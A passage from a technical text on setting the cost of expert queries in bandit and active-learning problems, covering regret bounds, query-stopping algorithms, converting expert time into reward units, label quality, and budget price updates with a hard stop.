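| 10 | 79 | 794 | 1,587 | 2,381 |

If the cost per query rises tenfold, the number of queries falls by a factor of about 4.6 and the total rises by a factor of about 2.2. Because B* depends on T and c only through T/c, an agent with 100,000 rounds and c = 1 should also make 1,710 queries. That is 1.7 per cent of its rounds, compared with 3.7 per cent for the agent with 10,000 rounds.

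When c is below about 0.007, the formula gives more than 10,000 queries. The agent can't make more queries than it has rounds, so it should query every time, and the problem is again close to an ordinary bandit.

Substituting B* into the total gives about 1.9κ^(2/3)(cA)^(1/3)T^(2/3). Tucker and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the c^(1/3)T^(2/3) factor in the worst case. A rough calculation suggests why. If two options differ by Δ, committing to the wrong one loses TΔ, while telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² answers and costs c/Δ². A large Δ takes few answers to detect and a tiny Δ makes the mistake almost harmless, so the worst case lies in between. The loss and the query cost are equal when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), and each is then c^(1/3)T^(2/3). With 10,000 rounds, this gap is about 0.02 at c = 0.1, 0.05 at c = 1 and 0.1 at c = 10, so a higher price makes larger differences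 too expensive to resolve.

This proof, like Efroni and colleagues', uses a problem in which one option is slightly better than the others, which are all equal. Here the better option's advantage is half of (c/T)^(1/3), and an agent that gets enough answers to find it pays c for each answer. The constant in the proof is positive only when there are more than six options, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of options.

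*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) also supports the (cA)^(1/3) in the total. It proves the same dependence on the cost and the number of options, apart from logarithmic factors, for a different kind of bandit, where rewards can change arbitrarily over time and the agent can pay to see the reward of any option, even one it didn't choose.

### When the gap is large and known

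Suppose instead that the designer knows the mean rewards of two options differ by Δ, but not which option is better. Each reward is Gaussian with variance 1. The agent queries each option B/2 times, then commits to the one with the higher average observed reward.

The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 2/√B, so the agent picks the wrong option with probability at most exp(−Δ²B/8). A wrong choice loses at most TΔ. The designer therefore minimises

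$$T\Delta\, e^{-\Delta^2 B/8} + cB,$$

which gives

$$B^* = \frac{8}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{T\Delta^3}{8c}\right).$$

With Δ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 235 queries at c = 0.1, 162 at c = 1 and 88 at c = 10. Each tenfold rise in the price c removes about 74 queries, whereas the same rise divides the number of queries by 4.6 when the options may be very close.

The reason is that answers lose their value faster when the gap is known than in the worst case. With a known gap of 0.5, every 74 extra answers make the bound on the chance of a wrong choice ten times smaller. One more query is then worth a tenth as much, so cutting the price to a tenth justifies only 74 more queries. In the worst case, the value of one more query falls only as B^(−3/2), so the same price cut justifies 4.6 times as many queries as before.

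The number of queries changes little with the price, so the total cost rises almost in proportion to the price. The total is about 27 at c = 0.1, 194 at c = 1 and 1,200 at c = 10.

*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) shows the same contrast in a more general setting, where the agent sees d features of each case before choosing. If the rewards can change arbitrarily over time, the unavoidable cost is of order (cAd)^(1/3)T^(2/3). If the average rewards stay fixed and the best option is always ahead by at least Δ, observations alone can cost about (cAd/Δ²) log T. In an ordinary bandit, the same observations would cost only about (1/Δ) log T for each worse option, because each observation loses Δ instead of a fixed c.

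Their two algorithms keep costs low in both situations without knowing in advance which applies. But one algorithm's guarantee gets much worse if some cases are rare, and the other's has extra logarithmic factors. Both guarantees assume that the agent knows exactly how often each kind of case occurs.

### What a tenfold mistake costs

Suppose the true cost of a query is 1, but the designer sets c to 0.1 or 10. The agent then makes the wrong number of queries, and each one still costs 1. The next table gives the totals from the two formulas, including query costs.

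| Value used for c | Queries, close options | Total, close options | Queries, known gap of 0.5 | Total, known gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,710 | 2,052 | 235 | 239 |
| 1 (correct) | 368 | 1,105 | 162 | 194 |
| 10 | 79 | 1,667 | 88 | 408 |

When the options may be close, setting c ten times too low adds 947 to the total, and setting it ten times too high adds 562. With a known gap, the same errors add only 45 and 214. The number of queries also changes much more when the options may be close. In percentage terms, however, setting c too high is worse with a known gap, where it more than doubles the total. A designer who is unsure of the price should therefore err on the low side when the gap is large, because a few surplus queries add little to the total, while a wrong choice lasts for thousands of rounds. With close options, setting c too low causes the larger loss.

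Both formulas come from bounds, so they don't give the exact best number of queries. For the known gap, using the exact Gaussian probability of a wrong choice instead of the bound gives about 168, 103 and 43 queries, well below the formula's 235, 162 and 88. The formula also ignores the reward lost during the queries. Half of them go to the worse option, so the average loss per query is 0.25. Adding this to c lowers the formula's 235 queries to about 195 but its 88 only to 87, because the loss matters mainly when c is small.

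The formula fails at very high prices. At c = 200 it gives a negative number of queries, yet one answer about each option would raise the chance of a correct choice from 50 to 64 per cent. That improvement is worth about 690, and the two queries cost 400.

### Algorithms that use the price to decide when to stop

Tucker and colleagues' simplest algorithm, Fixed-N, applies the close-options formula directly. It takes an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret after n observed rounds is at most K√n, queries in the first

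$$n = \left(\frac{TK}{2c}\right)^{2/3}$$

rounds, then lets the algorithm continue without new answers. This is B* with K in place of κ√A. The guarantee assumes that the average loss per round is no higher after the queries stop than it was before.

The value of K can affect the number of queries more than the price does. In their tests with two options, Tucker and colleagues used K = 8√(2 ln(2T/δ)), where δ limits the chance that the confidence intervals fail. With 10,000 rounds and their setting of δ = 0.5, K is about 37, compared with 1.4 when κ = 1. At c = 1, Fixed-N then makes about 3,240 queries instead of 368. Using a cautious constant from a proof can therefore cause a larger error than getting the price wrong by a factor of ten.

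Fixed-N makes the same number of queries however far apart the options turn out to be. Worth-it-Width, their second algorithm, keeps a confidence interval for each option and uses the highest lower end as a benchmark. It stops querying when no other option's upper end is above the benchmark by more than

$$w = \left(\frac{8c\,\ln(2AT/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With the same settings, w is about 0.10 at c = 0.1, 0.21 at c = 1 and 0.45 at c = 10. At a price of c = 10, the agent commits even if another option might be better by 0.4.

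A third algorithm, Delta Max Regret, decides in each round whether to query. It keeps an upper bound on the regret per round, excluding query costs, and queries if one more answer would lower the bound on all remaining regret by at least the query cost c. Suppose 5,000 rounds remain and an answer would lower the bound from 0.0600 to 0.0597 per round. The total reduction is 5,000 × 0.0003 = 1.5, so the agent queries at c = 1 but not at c = 2. An answer can lower the bound even if it leaves the preferred option unchanged, so the agent doesn't reject a first query just because that label alone wouldn't change its choice. The rule also works in contextual bandits, where an answer about an unusual case can lower the bound by more than an answer about a familiar one.

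Tucker and colleagues compared the three with an algorithm that always queries and with Krueger and colleagues' mind-changing cost heuristic. The main tests had two options with success rates of 0.5 ± Δ/2, a price of 1 per query, and horizons from 1,000 to 100,000 rounds, with 20 trials of each. Delta Max Regret did at least as well as Worth-it-Width throughout, and clearly better when the gap Δ was small. Neither Delta Max Regret nor the mind-changing heuristic was best everywhere. The heuristic commits to an option sooner and is more often wrong, which does little harm when the gap is small or the horizon is short. Delta Max Regret did better with larger gaps and longer horizons.

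The price also affected how the methods ranked. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material*, repeated the tests at prices from 0.01 to 100. Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width did better than the mind-changing heuristic at prices up to 1, but worse at higher prices. Simpler versions of Worth-it-Width that don't use the price to decide when to stop did about as well as the original at prices below 10, but worse at 10 and 100 when the options were close.

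With their usual cautious constants, all of Tucker and colleagues' algorithms did worse than chance in bandits of up to 40 rounds, the short horizons on which Schulze and Evans had tested their planner. Fixed-N and Delta Max Regret matched or beat the planner and the mind-changing heuristic only when δ was much larger. The values tested included 50 and 250, which are not valid probabilities. A designer with a short horizon should therefore treat these constants as settings to tune.

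One test used real records of which articles visitors clicked on Yahoo's front page. Over 1,000 rounds, at prices of 0.01 and 0.1 per observed click, Delta Max Regret did about as well as a linear model trained on all the data at no cost. Fixed-N improved more slowly because it queried more often than it needed to.

### Experiments at different prices

Krueger and colleagues tested bandit algorithms over 10,000 rounds at prices of 2 and 50 per query. Two of the algorithms ignored the price. One queried in round t with probability 1/t, so it made about ten queries on average, for a total cost of about 20 at the lower price and 490 at the higher. The other queried until its underlying bandit algorithm selected only one option. Both sometimes did poorly. The mind-changing heuristic, which does use the price, was never quite the best at either price, but it performed more consistently across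 the two.

Another comparison tested the heuristic against a stopping time fixed in advance, in a bandit with six options and a price of 2 per query. The best option succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the next best 50 per cent. The heuristic had slightly lower regret, including query costs, and changing its setting α affected regret much less than changing the fixed stopping time did.

Krueger and colleagues compared query prices of 1 and 10 in small Markov decision processes over 4,096 episodes. For a fixed value of information, their rule gives one tenth as many queries at the higher price, a larger reduction than under either formula for B*. In the chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, an agent that never queried did remarkably well at the higher price. They suggest two likely reasons. The task is difficult, so learning it takes many queries, and the agent's prior was optimistic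 about rewards, so it could behave reasonably well without any answers. With a pessimistic prior, an agent that never queried might have done much worse. They describe these experiments as preliminary, and they estimated the value of a query using only one sampled environment at a time.

Montreuil and colleagues provide a finer comparison. They raised the fee for an expert's temperature forecast in six steps, from 0.17 to 8.52, and retuned each method at every fee. However, their program learns the true outcome for free after every round.

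| Fee per query | Rounds with a query, Montreuil and colleagues' method | Rounds with a query, GLR-LinUCB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 96.0% | 55.4% |
| 0.51 | 79.4% | 47.9% |
| 0.85 | 9.7% | 39.3% |
| 1.28 | 8.2% | 30.6% |
| 2.13 | 1.9% | 18.5% |
| 8.52 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

GLR-LinUCB, an existing bandit algorithm that restarts its learning when it detects a change in the data, gradually queries less often as the fee rises. The query rate of Montreuil and colleagues' own method, however, falls from 79 to 10 per cent when the fee rises by only two thirds. Some of that drop may come from the retuning, but a fairly small error in the fee could change the experts' workload eightfold.

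At the highest fee, GLR-LinUCB had an average cost of 5.11 per round, including fees. Never asking the expert would have cost 4.18, and Montreuil and colleagues' method, which almost never asked, cost 4.17. GLR-LinUCB's queries were making it worse than using no expert at all, but a designer who compared only the two methods would see only that GLR-LinUCB was the worse one.

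## Converting expert time into units of reward

A researcher can choose any query cost c in an experiment, but a designer working with a real expert has to calculate it. The expert's time is measured in minutes or pounds, while the agent's reward is measured in other units, such as replies that are better than the standard one. The query cost therefore depends on an exchange rate, which is the number of units of task reward that the designer treats as worth the same as one unit of expert time or money.

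### From minutes to reward

Let h be the hours of expert time that one more query uses, w the value of one of those hours in pounds, k any other expense that the query causes, and v the worth in pounds of one unit of task reward. Then

$$c = \frac{hw + k}{v}.$$

The support team's expert takes 20 minutes to compare a new reply with the standard one. At £120 an hour, with no other expenses, a label costs £40. The value of v depends on what a unit of reward stands for. Suppose that each better reply saves the company a follow-up call, each worse reply causes one, and a call costs £10 to handle. Then v is £10 and c = 40/10 = 4, so the best batch is seven labels. They cost £280 and have a gross value of 42.6 units, or £426, which leaves £146. If only half of the replies affect whether the customer calls, v is £5 and c = 8, so no batch is worth ordering.

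The £10 is the value of one unit in one use, because the model already accounts for the 1,000 uses. A manager may find it easier to estimate the value of the whole project. If switching to a good method would be worth £4,000 in total, and the model predicts it would earn 400 units, v is again £10.

### What one more query uses up

The expert's minutes are the easiest part to measure, and timing a few real queries is safer than guessing. But time may not reflect all of the effort. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which is about people who train robots with feedback, treats the number of queries, the time per query and the mental load as separate measures of effort. Ten minutes of close legal reading may leave an expert less fit for other work than twenty minutes of routine checks.

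Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, in *Active Learning for Decision-Making*, list further expenses for firms that question their customers: the cost of approaching people, the incentives that persuade them to answer, and their annoyance at being asked. They also count the profit a firm loses when it shows visitors a random offer in order to learn, instead of one it knows to be profitable. In a bandit, this lost profit should stay out of c, because the task reward already includes it. If the cook serves a worse soup to learn about it, the diners' lower enjoyment is already in the total, and subtracting it again would make the cook ask too seldom.

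Interruptions matter more when the team buys labels one at a time. Suppose the expert needs 10 minutes to get back into other work after each interruption. Each single label then takes half an hour, which costs £60, so c = 6. A batch of seven causes only one interruption, which adds £20, or 2 units, to its total cost. Buying singly still has the higher net gain, at 27.5 against 12.6 for the batch. If the expert needs an hour to recover, however, a single label costs 16 units. That is above the limit of about 14.6 for buying singly, while the batch still has a net gain of 2.6.

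Standby pay depends on how long the expert is on call, not on the number of queries. If a doctor gets £30 for each hour on call, a second query in the same hour adds no standby pay, so the £30 isn't part of c, the price per query. It still matters when deciding how long to keep the doctor available. In a plain bandit, the agent can make all its queries first, so the hospital can end the standby arrangement as soon as the agent stops querying.

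Waiting for an answer can also be expensive. Suppose the team sends 50 replies a day, and the 1,000 uses include the standard replies it sends while it waits. Each day's wait then removes 5 per cent of the uses in which a better method could help. For a batch of seven labels, this lowers the gross value by about 2.1 units, or £21. The team can account for this by shortening the horizon in the model or by adding £21 to the price of the order, but doing both would count the delay twice.

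Chick and Gans (2007), in *Economic Analysis of Simulation Selection Problems*, price delay using a discount rate, the rate at which money loses value by arriving later. They study a manager who can simulate a new design on a computer before deciding whether to build it. In one example, a run takes 20 minutes on a machine that costs $3 an hour, so it costs $1. At their discount rate of 10 per cent a year, delaying a $1 million project by 20 minutes adds an unbilled cost of about $3.80.

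Even a cost of $1 per run has a large effect, because the manager may pay it thousands of times. If the average result so far is a gain of $100,000, the manager should approve the design only after 274 days of simulation when runs are free, but after 44 days when each run costs $1.

### Money the team has already spent

Suppose the expert needs written instructions, which cost £200 to prepare. If the instructions don't exist yet, the team should drop the idea, because £200 is more than the £146 it expects to net from seven labels. If they already exist, the team should order seven labels at £40 each, because the £200 has already been spent.

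In accounts, such an expense is often spread over the queries. Here that would raise the apparent cost of a label to about £69 and c to 6.9, so a team that had already finished its instructions would order no labels. The £200 affects whether to begin, but once spent, it shouldn't affect how many labels the team buys.

Chick and Gans treat the cost of building a simulator in the same way. In their example, the simulator takes $250,000 and three months to build. If a manager thinks the new design is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, with a standard deviation of $5 million, the expected gain from building the simulator is $1.7 million. If the manager expects an improvement of $4 million, with the same standard deviation, the gain falls to $250,000. If the expected improvement is above about $5.1 million, the manager should adopt the design without simulating it.

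Wages can also be a sunk cost, for example once a hospital has booked a doctor for three weeks. An extra query then has only an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever the doctor would otherwise have done in that time.

### The value of an expert's hour

An hourly wage is a fair value for w if the organisation can buy as many hours as it wants at that wage. If it can't, an hour may be worth much more than the wage. Suppose a clinic pays a doctor £120 an hour, an hour of the doctor's treatment is worth £300 to patients, and no other doctor is available. A 20-minute query then displaces treatment worth £100. At £10 per unit of reward, c is 10 instead of 4, which would change the result of the support team's calculation from seven labels to none.

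The clinic shouldn't add the £40 of wages to the £100, because it pays the doctor either way. A query costs almost nothing while the doctor is waiting for a patient.

The first few queries of the week will probably fill the expert's spare time, while later ones displace routine paperwork and then appointments. A single value of c is therefore an approximation that holds over some range of hours. A designer who expects the agent to use more than the spare time should set c according to the work the queries will displace.

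Some models include both a cost per query and a limit on the number of queries. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts a cost for the person's limited time and attention and sets a feedback budget. If the budget binds on average, the agent acts as if each query cost c + λ, where λ is the budget's shadow price. The designer should then exclude from c any scarcity that the budget already represents. In the clinic's case, c could represent the cost of interrupting the doctor, while the budget represents the shortage of hours.

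### Reporting a figure that may be wrong

The least certain number in the support team's calculation is v. The team can keep the cost of a label at £40 and report the values of v at which its decision would change, rather than report that c is 4.

| Worth of one unit of reward | Query cost, c | Best batch |
|---|---|---|
| Below £6.17 | Above 6.48 | No labels |
| £6.17 to £7.89 | 5.07 to 6.48 | Five labels |
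| £7.89 to £10.35 | 3.86 to 5.07 | Seven labels |
| Above £10.35 | Below 3.86 | Nine or more |

A manager may be unsure whether a better reply is worth £9 or £10 but still be sure that it is worth more than £8, which is nearly enough to justify seven labels. The same thresholds can be expressed in terms of the expert's time. If v is £10, the team should order seven labels when an hour is worth between about £116 and £152, five when it is worth between £152 and £194, and none above that. The estimate of £120 is close to the £116 threshold, so a slightly cheaper expert would justify a larger order.

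The team should also report what a mistake would cost.

| Order | Net gain if a unit is worth £10 | Net gain if a unit is worth £5 |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | £0 | £0 |
| Five labels | £124 | −£38 |
| Seven labels | £146 | −£67 |

If the two values of v are equally likely, five labels have the highest expected gain, at £43. The team gets the same answer by using the average value of a unit, £7.50, which makes c about 5.3. It shouldn't average the two query costs, 4 and 8, because that gives 6, which is too high. Using 6 wouldn't change the answer here, but it could in a closer case.

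The team could also investigate v before ordering. If it learned the true value, it would order seven labels in one case and none in the other, for an expected gain of £73. Knowing v is therefore worth about £30, less than the price of one label. An hour with the call records might be worthwhile if it costs less than £30, but a month-long study of customer behaviour wouldn't be.

### When the reward has no price

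Many rewards have no obvious value in pounds. Examples are benchmark scores and the scores from a model trained on people's comparisons of two answers. In the usual version of such a model, only differences between scores are meaningful, and a difference of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. An overseer can interpret a 73 per cent preference rate more easily than "one unit" of reward, but that rate still has no obvious value in pounds.

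The designer only needs to know how many hours of expert time are worth one unit of reward, not what those hours cost in pounds. One way to find out is to ask the overseer, the person responsible for the system, to choose between saving expert hours and improving performance. Suppose an agent scores 70 on a benchmark, and the overseer would spend 6 expert hours to raise that score by 1.5 points, wouldn't spend 20, and finds the choice hard at about 12. A point is then worth about 8 hours. A query that takes 20 minutes uses one third of an hour, so c = (1/3)/8, or about 0.04 points.

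This method's weakness is that people may not have a stable exchange rate to report. The designer can check by also asking how many hours the overseer would give up for 3 points. If the overseer would now give up only 15 hours, a point is worth 5 hours and c is about 0.07. The first points may matter more, or the overseer may be guessing. An overseer who has never seen what a system with a score of 73 can do is in a poor position to choose. It helps to show the overseer examples of the system's work at each score, and to use the range from 0.04 to 0.07 for c instead of an average.

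A second method is to infer the shadow price from an existing budget. Suppose the company has always allowed five labels per project. Five is the support team's best batch size at any price from 5.07 to 6.48 units of reward per label. If each label costs £40, the company has been acting as if a unit of reward were worth between £6.17 and £7.89.

Using a budget's shadow price as the cost of a label works only if whoever set the budget compared its cost with its benefit. If they copied it from last year's plan, the shadow price only restates that plan in different units. Using the price to decide whether the budget is the right size would also be circular, because the price is derived from the budget. Some budgets, such as three labels in a batch, don't correspond to any price. The method is more useful for applying a carefully made judgement from one project to another, provided that both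 measure reward in the same units.

The third method is to plot the attainable reward against the number of queries and let the overseer choose a point on the curve. This avoids setting an exchange rate between expert time and reward, and the overseer can see where further queries would add little. The horizontal axis should express the queries in expert hours. Chaudhari and colleagues express every budget as a percentage of the distinct states in a dataset, which makes tasks of very different sizes comparable but doesn't show how long the labelling would take.

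The third method is difficult because someone has to draw the curve first. The support team can calculate its curve because it has a model of what the labels will show. Most teams would need results from a simulation or a similar past project, or would have to buy many labels before knowing whether they needed them. The choice also applies only to that curve, so if the team later expects 2,000 uses instead of 1,000, the overseer has to choose again from a new one. With a value for c, the designer could recalculate instead.

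When the overseer has seen the system at several levels of performance, it is probably best to start with direct questions. The plot is a good check on the answers. If an overseer's stated rate implies nine labels but they pick five when they look at the curve, at least one judgement is wrong.

### The dispute over a single currency

Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, assume that an organisation can express labelling costs and the harm from a program's errors in the same currency. They think designers can easily meet this requirement, because "appropriate real-world conversions" can convert different currencies into one. Their program estimates how much each label would reduce the expected cost of errors, subtracts the label's price, and requests the label with the highest result. It stops when the highest result is negative. They acknowledge that the program can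 stop too early, since a group of labels may be worth buying even when no single label is.

Their example is a program that sorts one person's voicemail. Labelling costs $0.01 per second of message, and each error costs $10. A 30-second message therefore costs $0.30 to label, which is worth paying if the label prevents at least 0.03 errors on average. The program started with one message of each kind, then chose 20 to label from a set of 207. When the task was to identify whether the caller was personally close to the recipient, total cost averaged about $519, compared with $635 when messages were chosen at random. For identifying calls from mobile phones, the averages were $632 and $728. For identifying urgent messages, the two methods did about equally well, and both were right only 53 per cent of the time.

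These results are weak evidence that the exchange rate was right. Kapoor and colleagues assumed both the cent and the $10, and errors made up nearly all of the total. Twenty one-minute messages would cost $12 to label, so even a labelling price several times higher would have added little to the total.

Chick and Gans give a better reason for measuring costs and rewards in the same unit. Many methods for comparing designs stop when the chance of a wrong choice falls below a fixed level, such as 5 per cent. In their example where simulation runs are free, it is best to stop at a 0.01 per cent chance of error if the design appears to be worth $10 million, and at nearly 10 per cent if it appears to be worth $100,000. No fixed level suits both cases, because the right level depends on what an error or a delay would cost. Their example is easy, though, because the reward is already money.

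Tomanek and Hahn (2010), in *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning*, doubt that expert time can generally be converted into units of reward. In their task, annotators mark the names of people, places and organisations in newspaper sentences, and a program learns to do the same. The cost of a sentence is the number of seconds it takes to mark, and its benefit is a score that is higher when the program's prediction is less certain. Tomanek and Hahn call the two "clearly incommensurable" and see no evident way to express the score in money.

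They tried three ways of combining benefit and cost without converting them to a common unit. The first sets a maximum number of seconds per sentence and otherwise ignores cost, so it rejects even an extremely useful sentence that is one second over the limit. The second ranks the sentences by benefit and by cost, then takes a weighted average of the two ranks. The third divides the benefit score by the number of seconds.

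Dividing the raw score by annotation time in seconds did worse than choosing sentences at random. A score twice as high didn't mean that a sentence was twice as useful, so the ratio had no clear meaning. Tomanek and Hahn then transformed the score with an exponential function, which brought it closer to a straight-line relationship with their best available proxy for usefulness. The corrected ratio did better than ignoring cost, at least early in training. They suspect that the same fault explains why a 2008 method by Settles, Craven and Friedland, which divided a similar score by annotation time, often did worse than one that ignored cost.

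The two sides are partly pricing different things. Kapoor and colleagues put a price on errors, which have consequences for someone, while Tomanek and Hahn had only a measure of the program's confidence, which nobody values for its own sake. In the query problem, the value of information is already in units of task reward, so if it is estimated well, it measures something that matters in itself, as the price of errors does. An agent that queries whenever its uncertainty exceeds c repeats the mistake of using the raw ratio.

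Methods that don't use a currency still require a judgement about how much reward is worth relative to expert time. The weighted average of ranks worked well when benefit had a weight of 0.75, but did no better than random choice at equal weights. That weight is an exchange rate, and is harder to interpret than pounds per unit of reward.

Tomanek and Hahn's doubt matters most when the agent has to decide whether to ask at all. With a fixed number of hours, the agent only has to rank queries by reward per hour, and multiplying every benefit by the same unknown number doesn't change the ranking. But to decide when to stop before the hours run out, it needs that number.

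### When some queries take longer than others

Using a single value of c assumes that every query costs about the same. Tomanek and Hahn's timings test this directly. Of the 3,113 sentences, a quarter took more than 7.5 seconds to mark and just under a tenth took more than 15. A limit of 7.5 seconds also reduced the accuracy the program could eventually reach, so the slow sentences contained things it needed to learn.

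Worse, an agent doesn't pick its queries at random. The confidence score that Tomanek and Hahn used tends to select long sentences, and they cite an earlier study by Hachey, Alex and Becker in which selected examples were harder on average than random ones. A designer who averages the times of 50 random queries will therefore set c too low for the agent's queries, so it is better to time queries that the agent has selected. If the support team's agent picked replies that took 30 minutes instead of 20, a label would cost £60, c would be 6, and the best batch would be five labels instead of seven.

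Counting queries can hide the problem entirely. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) argue for judging sampling methods by their cost, which they estimate in hours. On a standard collection of English text, they reached 96.5 per cent accuracy in labelling parts of speech with 77 per cent fewer hours than random selection. Tomanek and Hahn also measured time. Their best method asked people to mark only the uncertain words in each chosen sentence and reached a set level of accuracy in 2,806 seconds, whereas random selection took more than 6,060.

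If query costs differ predictably, the agent can use a separate price for each query, as Kapoor and colleagues did using voicemail length. The agent has to predict the cost from something it can see before the query, because the true time is known only afterwards. If the prediction is poor, the agent will keep choosing items that look quick to label but aren't.

*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) describes a learner with a budget that repeatedly chooses among several experts, here language models, whose responses cost different amounts to evaluate. The number of times the learner uses an expert between evaluations is proportional to the cost of evaluating that expert. If one evaluation costs £10 and another £40, the learner might evaluate the first expert after every 5 uses and the second after every 20, spending £2 per use on either one. This rule keeps total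 spending within the budget, but it doesn't account for whether evaluating the more expensive expert would be more useful.

### Paying less for a worse label

So far only the price has varied, but in practice a designer can often choose a quicker, less reliable label. Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic, in *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, let the learner set a time limit for each label, and so control its quality. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a similar trade-off in how the question is asked. A yes-or-no rating takes little effort but carries less information than a finer scale, so the robot needs more ratings.

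The support team can work out whether hurried labels are worth buying. Suppose the expert spends 10 minutes on each reply instead of 20 and gives the wrong label a quarter of the time. The price halves to £20, so c = 2, but a good method now gets a +1 only 60 per cent of the time and a bad method 40 per cent. The team should switch only if the +1s outnumber the −1s by at least four, instead of two. The gross value of five labels falls from 32.4 to 2.9, and a batch of any size is worth less than 1.5 per label, which is below the price of 2. The team should therefore buy seven careful labels at c = 4 instead of any hurried ones.

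A larger stake could reverse this, because a team with 10,000 uses could afford enough hurried labels to average out the errors. The value of a label doesn't fall in proportion to its price, so the designer has to recalculate the value of information for each label quality available.

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) measures a similar trade for advice instead of rewards. The table shows the total reward an agent earned with advice about different shares of the states. A program gave the advice in the first two columns, and one person gave it in the last two. The researchers then added uncertainty artificially. Without advice, the agent earned 698.

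| Uncertainty added | All states | 20 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |

Advice given with certainty about 5 per cent of the states was worth slightly more than advice about all of them at an uncertainty of 0.4. When the advice was certain, increasing its coverage from 10 per cent of the states to all of them added very little, so a designer with more money to spend would do better to buy more certain advice. The columns differ in who gave the advice and which states it covered, as well as in quantity. That may be why, at an uncertainty of 0.4, the person did better with 10 per cent of the states than the program did with 20 per cent.

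### When the expert can copy an AI's answer

Label quality also depends on how the expert is paid, particularly if an AI system drafts the answer and the expert checks it. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) model a worker who can either examine the draft or accept it unread. The employer sees whether the final answer is right but not the worker's effort. Careful checking improves the answer only when the draft is wrong, so paying for correct answers gives the worker less reason to check as the AI improves.

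In the simplest version of Yin and colleagues' model, a worker who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the AI's errors, and the effort costs the worker ½e². Suppose these costs are in pounds and the employer wants the worker to catch 80 per cent of errors, which costs the worker 32p a task. The employer has to pay £4 for each correct answer if the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and £40 if it is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

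Their remedy is to plant errors in a small share of tasks. The employer, who knows the right answer to these tasks, shows the worker a wrong draft and pays a bonus if the worker corrects it. With planted errors in 10 per cent of tasks, a bonus of £8 produces the same 80 per cent effort. The expected bonus is 0.1 × 0.8 × £8 = 64p per task, however accurate the AI is. In tests on survey and protein data, the method matched the statistical precision of the alternatives for about 80 and 70 per cent less money, respectively. However, the tests used the same simple formula for effort, and the theory assumes that workers know the rules and respond rationally. Real workers may care about doing the job well or learn to recognise the planted errors.

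Setting c from 20 minutes at £120 an hour therefore captures the price of the expert's time, which may not be the price of a careful judgement. Planted tasks also take time without producing new labels. If the support team's expert worked from AI drafts and one task in ten had a planted error, nine useful labels would cost as much as ten, or £44.44 each before bonuses. With v at £10, c would rise from 4 to 4.4, and seven labels would still be the best batch. If the team skipped the planted tasks to save money and the expert began to accept drafts unread, the labels would mostly repeat the AI's opinion, and the figures for gross value would no longer apply.

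## Adjusting the cost during a run and checking the result

A team that has booked a fixed number of expert hours already knows its budget, so it doesn't need an exchange rate. But the agent still needs a price per query to decide in which rounds to query the expert. That price is the multiplier λ, and calculating it in advance requires a good model of the task. The designer can instead start with a guess and correct it as the agent runs.

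### The price update

A budget of B queries over T rounds allows B/T queries per round. After each block of rounds, the designer compares this target with the rate at which the agent actually asked, and sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\Big(\text{observed rate} - \frac{B}{T}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The step size η controls how much the price changes when the query rate differs from the target. Suppose the budget is 500 queries over 10,000 rounds, so the target rate is 0.05, and the price starts at λ = 1 with η = 10. If the agent makes eight queries in 100 rounds, a rate of 0.08, the price rises to 1 + 10 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 1.3. If it then makes four queries in the next 100 rounds, the price falls to 1.2. The max stops the price from going below zero, because a negative price would reward the agent for querying.

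Primal-dual methods adjust a policy and a price together. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use the same update as their baseline for simulated robots that must reach a goal while limiting contact with hazards. They note that rescaling the rewards requires rescaling both η and the price.

### The hard stop

The price discourages queries but doesn't forbid them. A firm limit needs a hard stop, a line of code that refuses any query after the first B. No run can then exceed the budget, no matter how badly the price works or the agent behaves. The agent could still run out of queries before it needs them most, so the price has to spread them out.

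The update does limit how far the agent can get ahead of the plan. Every excess query raises the price, so with blocks of W rounds,

$$\text{queries above plan} \;\le\; \frac{W\,(\lambda_{\text{now}} - \lambda_{\text{start}})}{\eta}.$$

With blocks of 100 rounds and η = 10, if the price has risen from 1 to 3, the agent is at most 20 queries ahead. The price alone doesn't guarantee this figure in advance, because nobody knows how high the price will go.

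*The Best of Many Worlds* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020) combines the update with a hard stop for problems such as an airline's choice of which fares to accept. They prove that their method never uses up the budget much too early, whatever order the requests come in. Suppose no answer is worth more than 1, the price starts at 0, and the designer updates it after every round with η = 0.01. The agent stops asking once the price exceeds 1, so the price can't go above about 1.01 and the agent never gets more than about 101 queries ahead of an even pace. The 500 queries therefore last until at least round 7,980. With 100 times as many rounds and queries and η = 0.001, they last for at least 98 per cent of the run.

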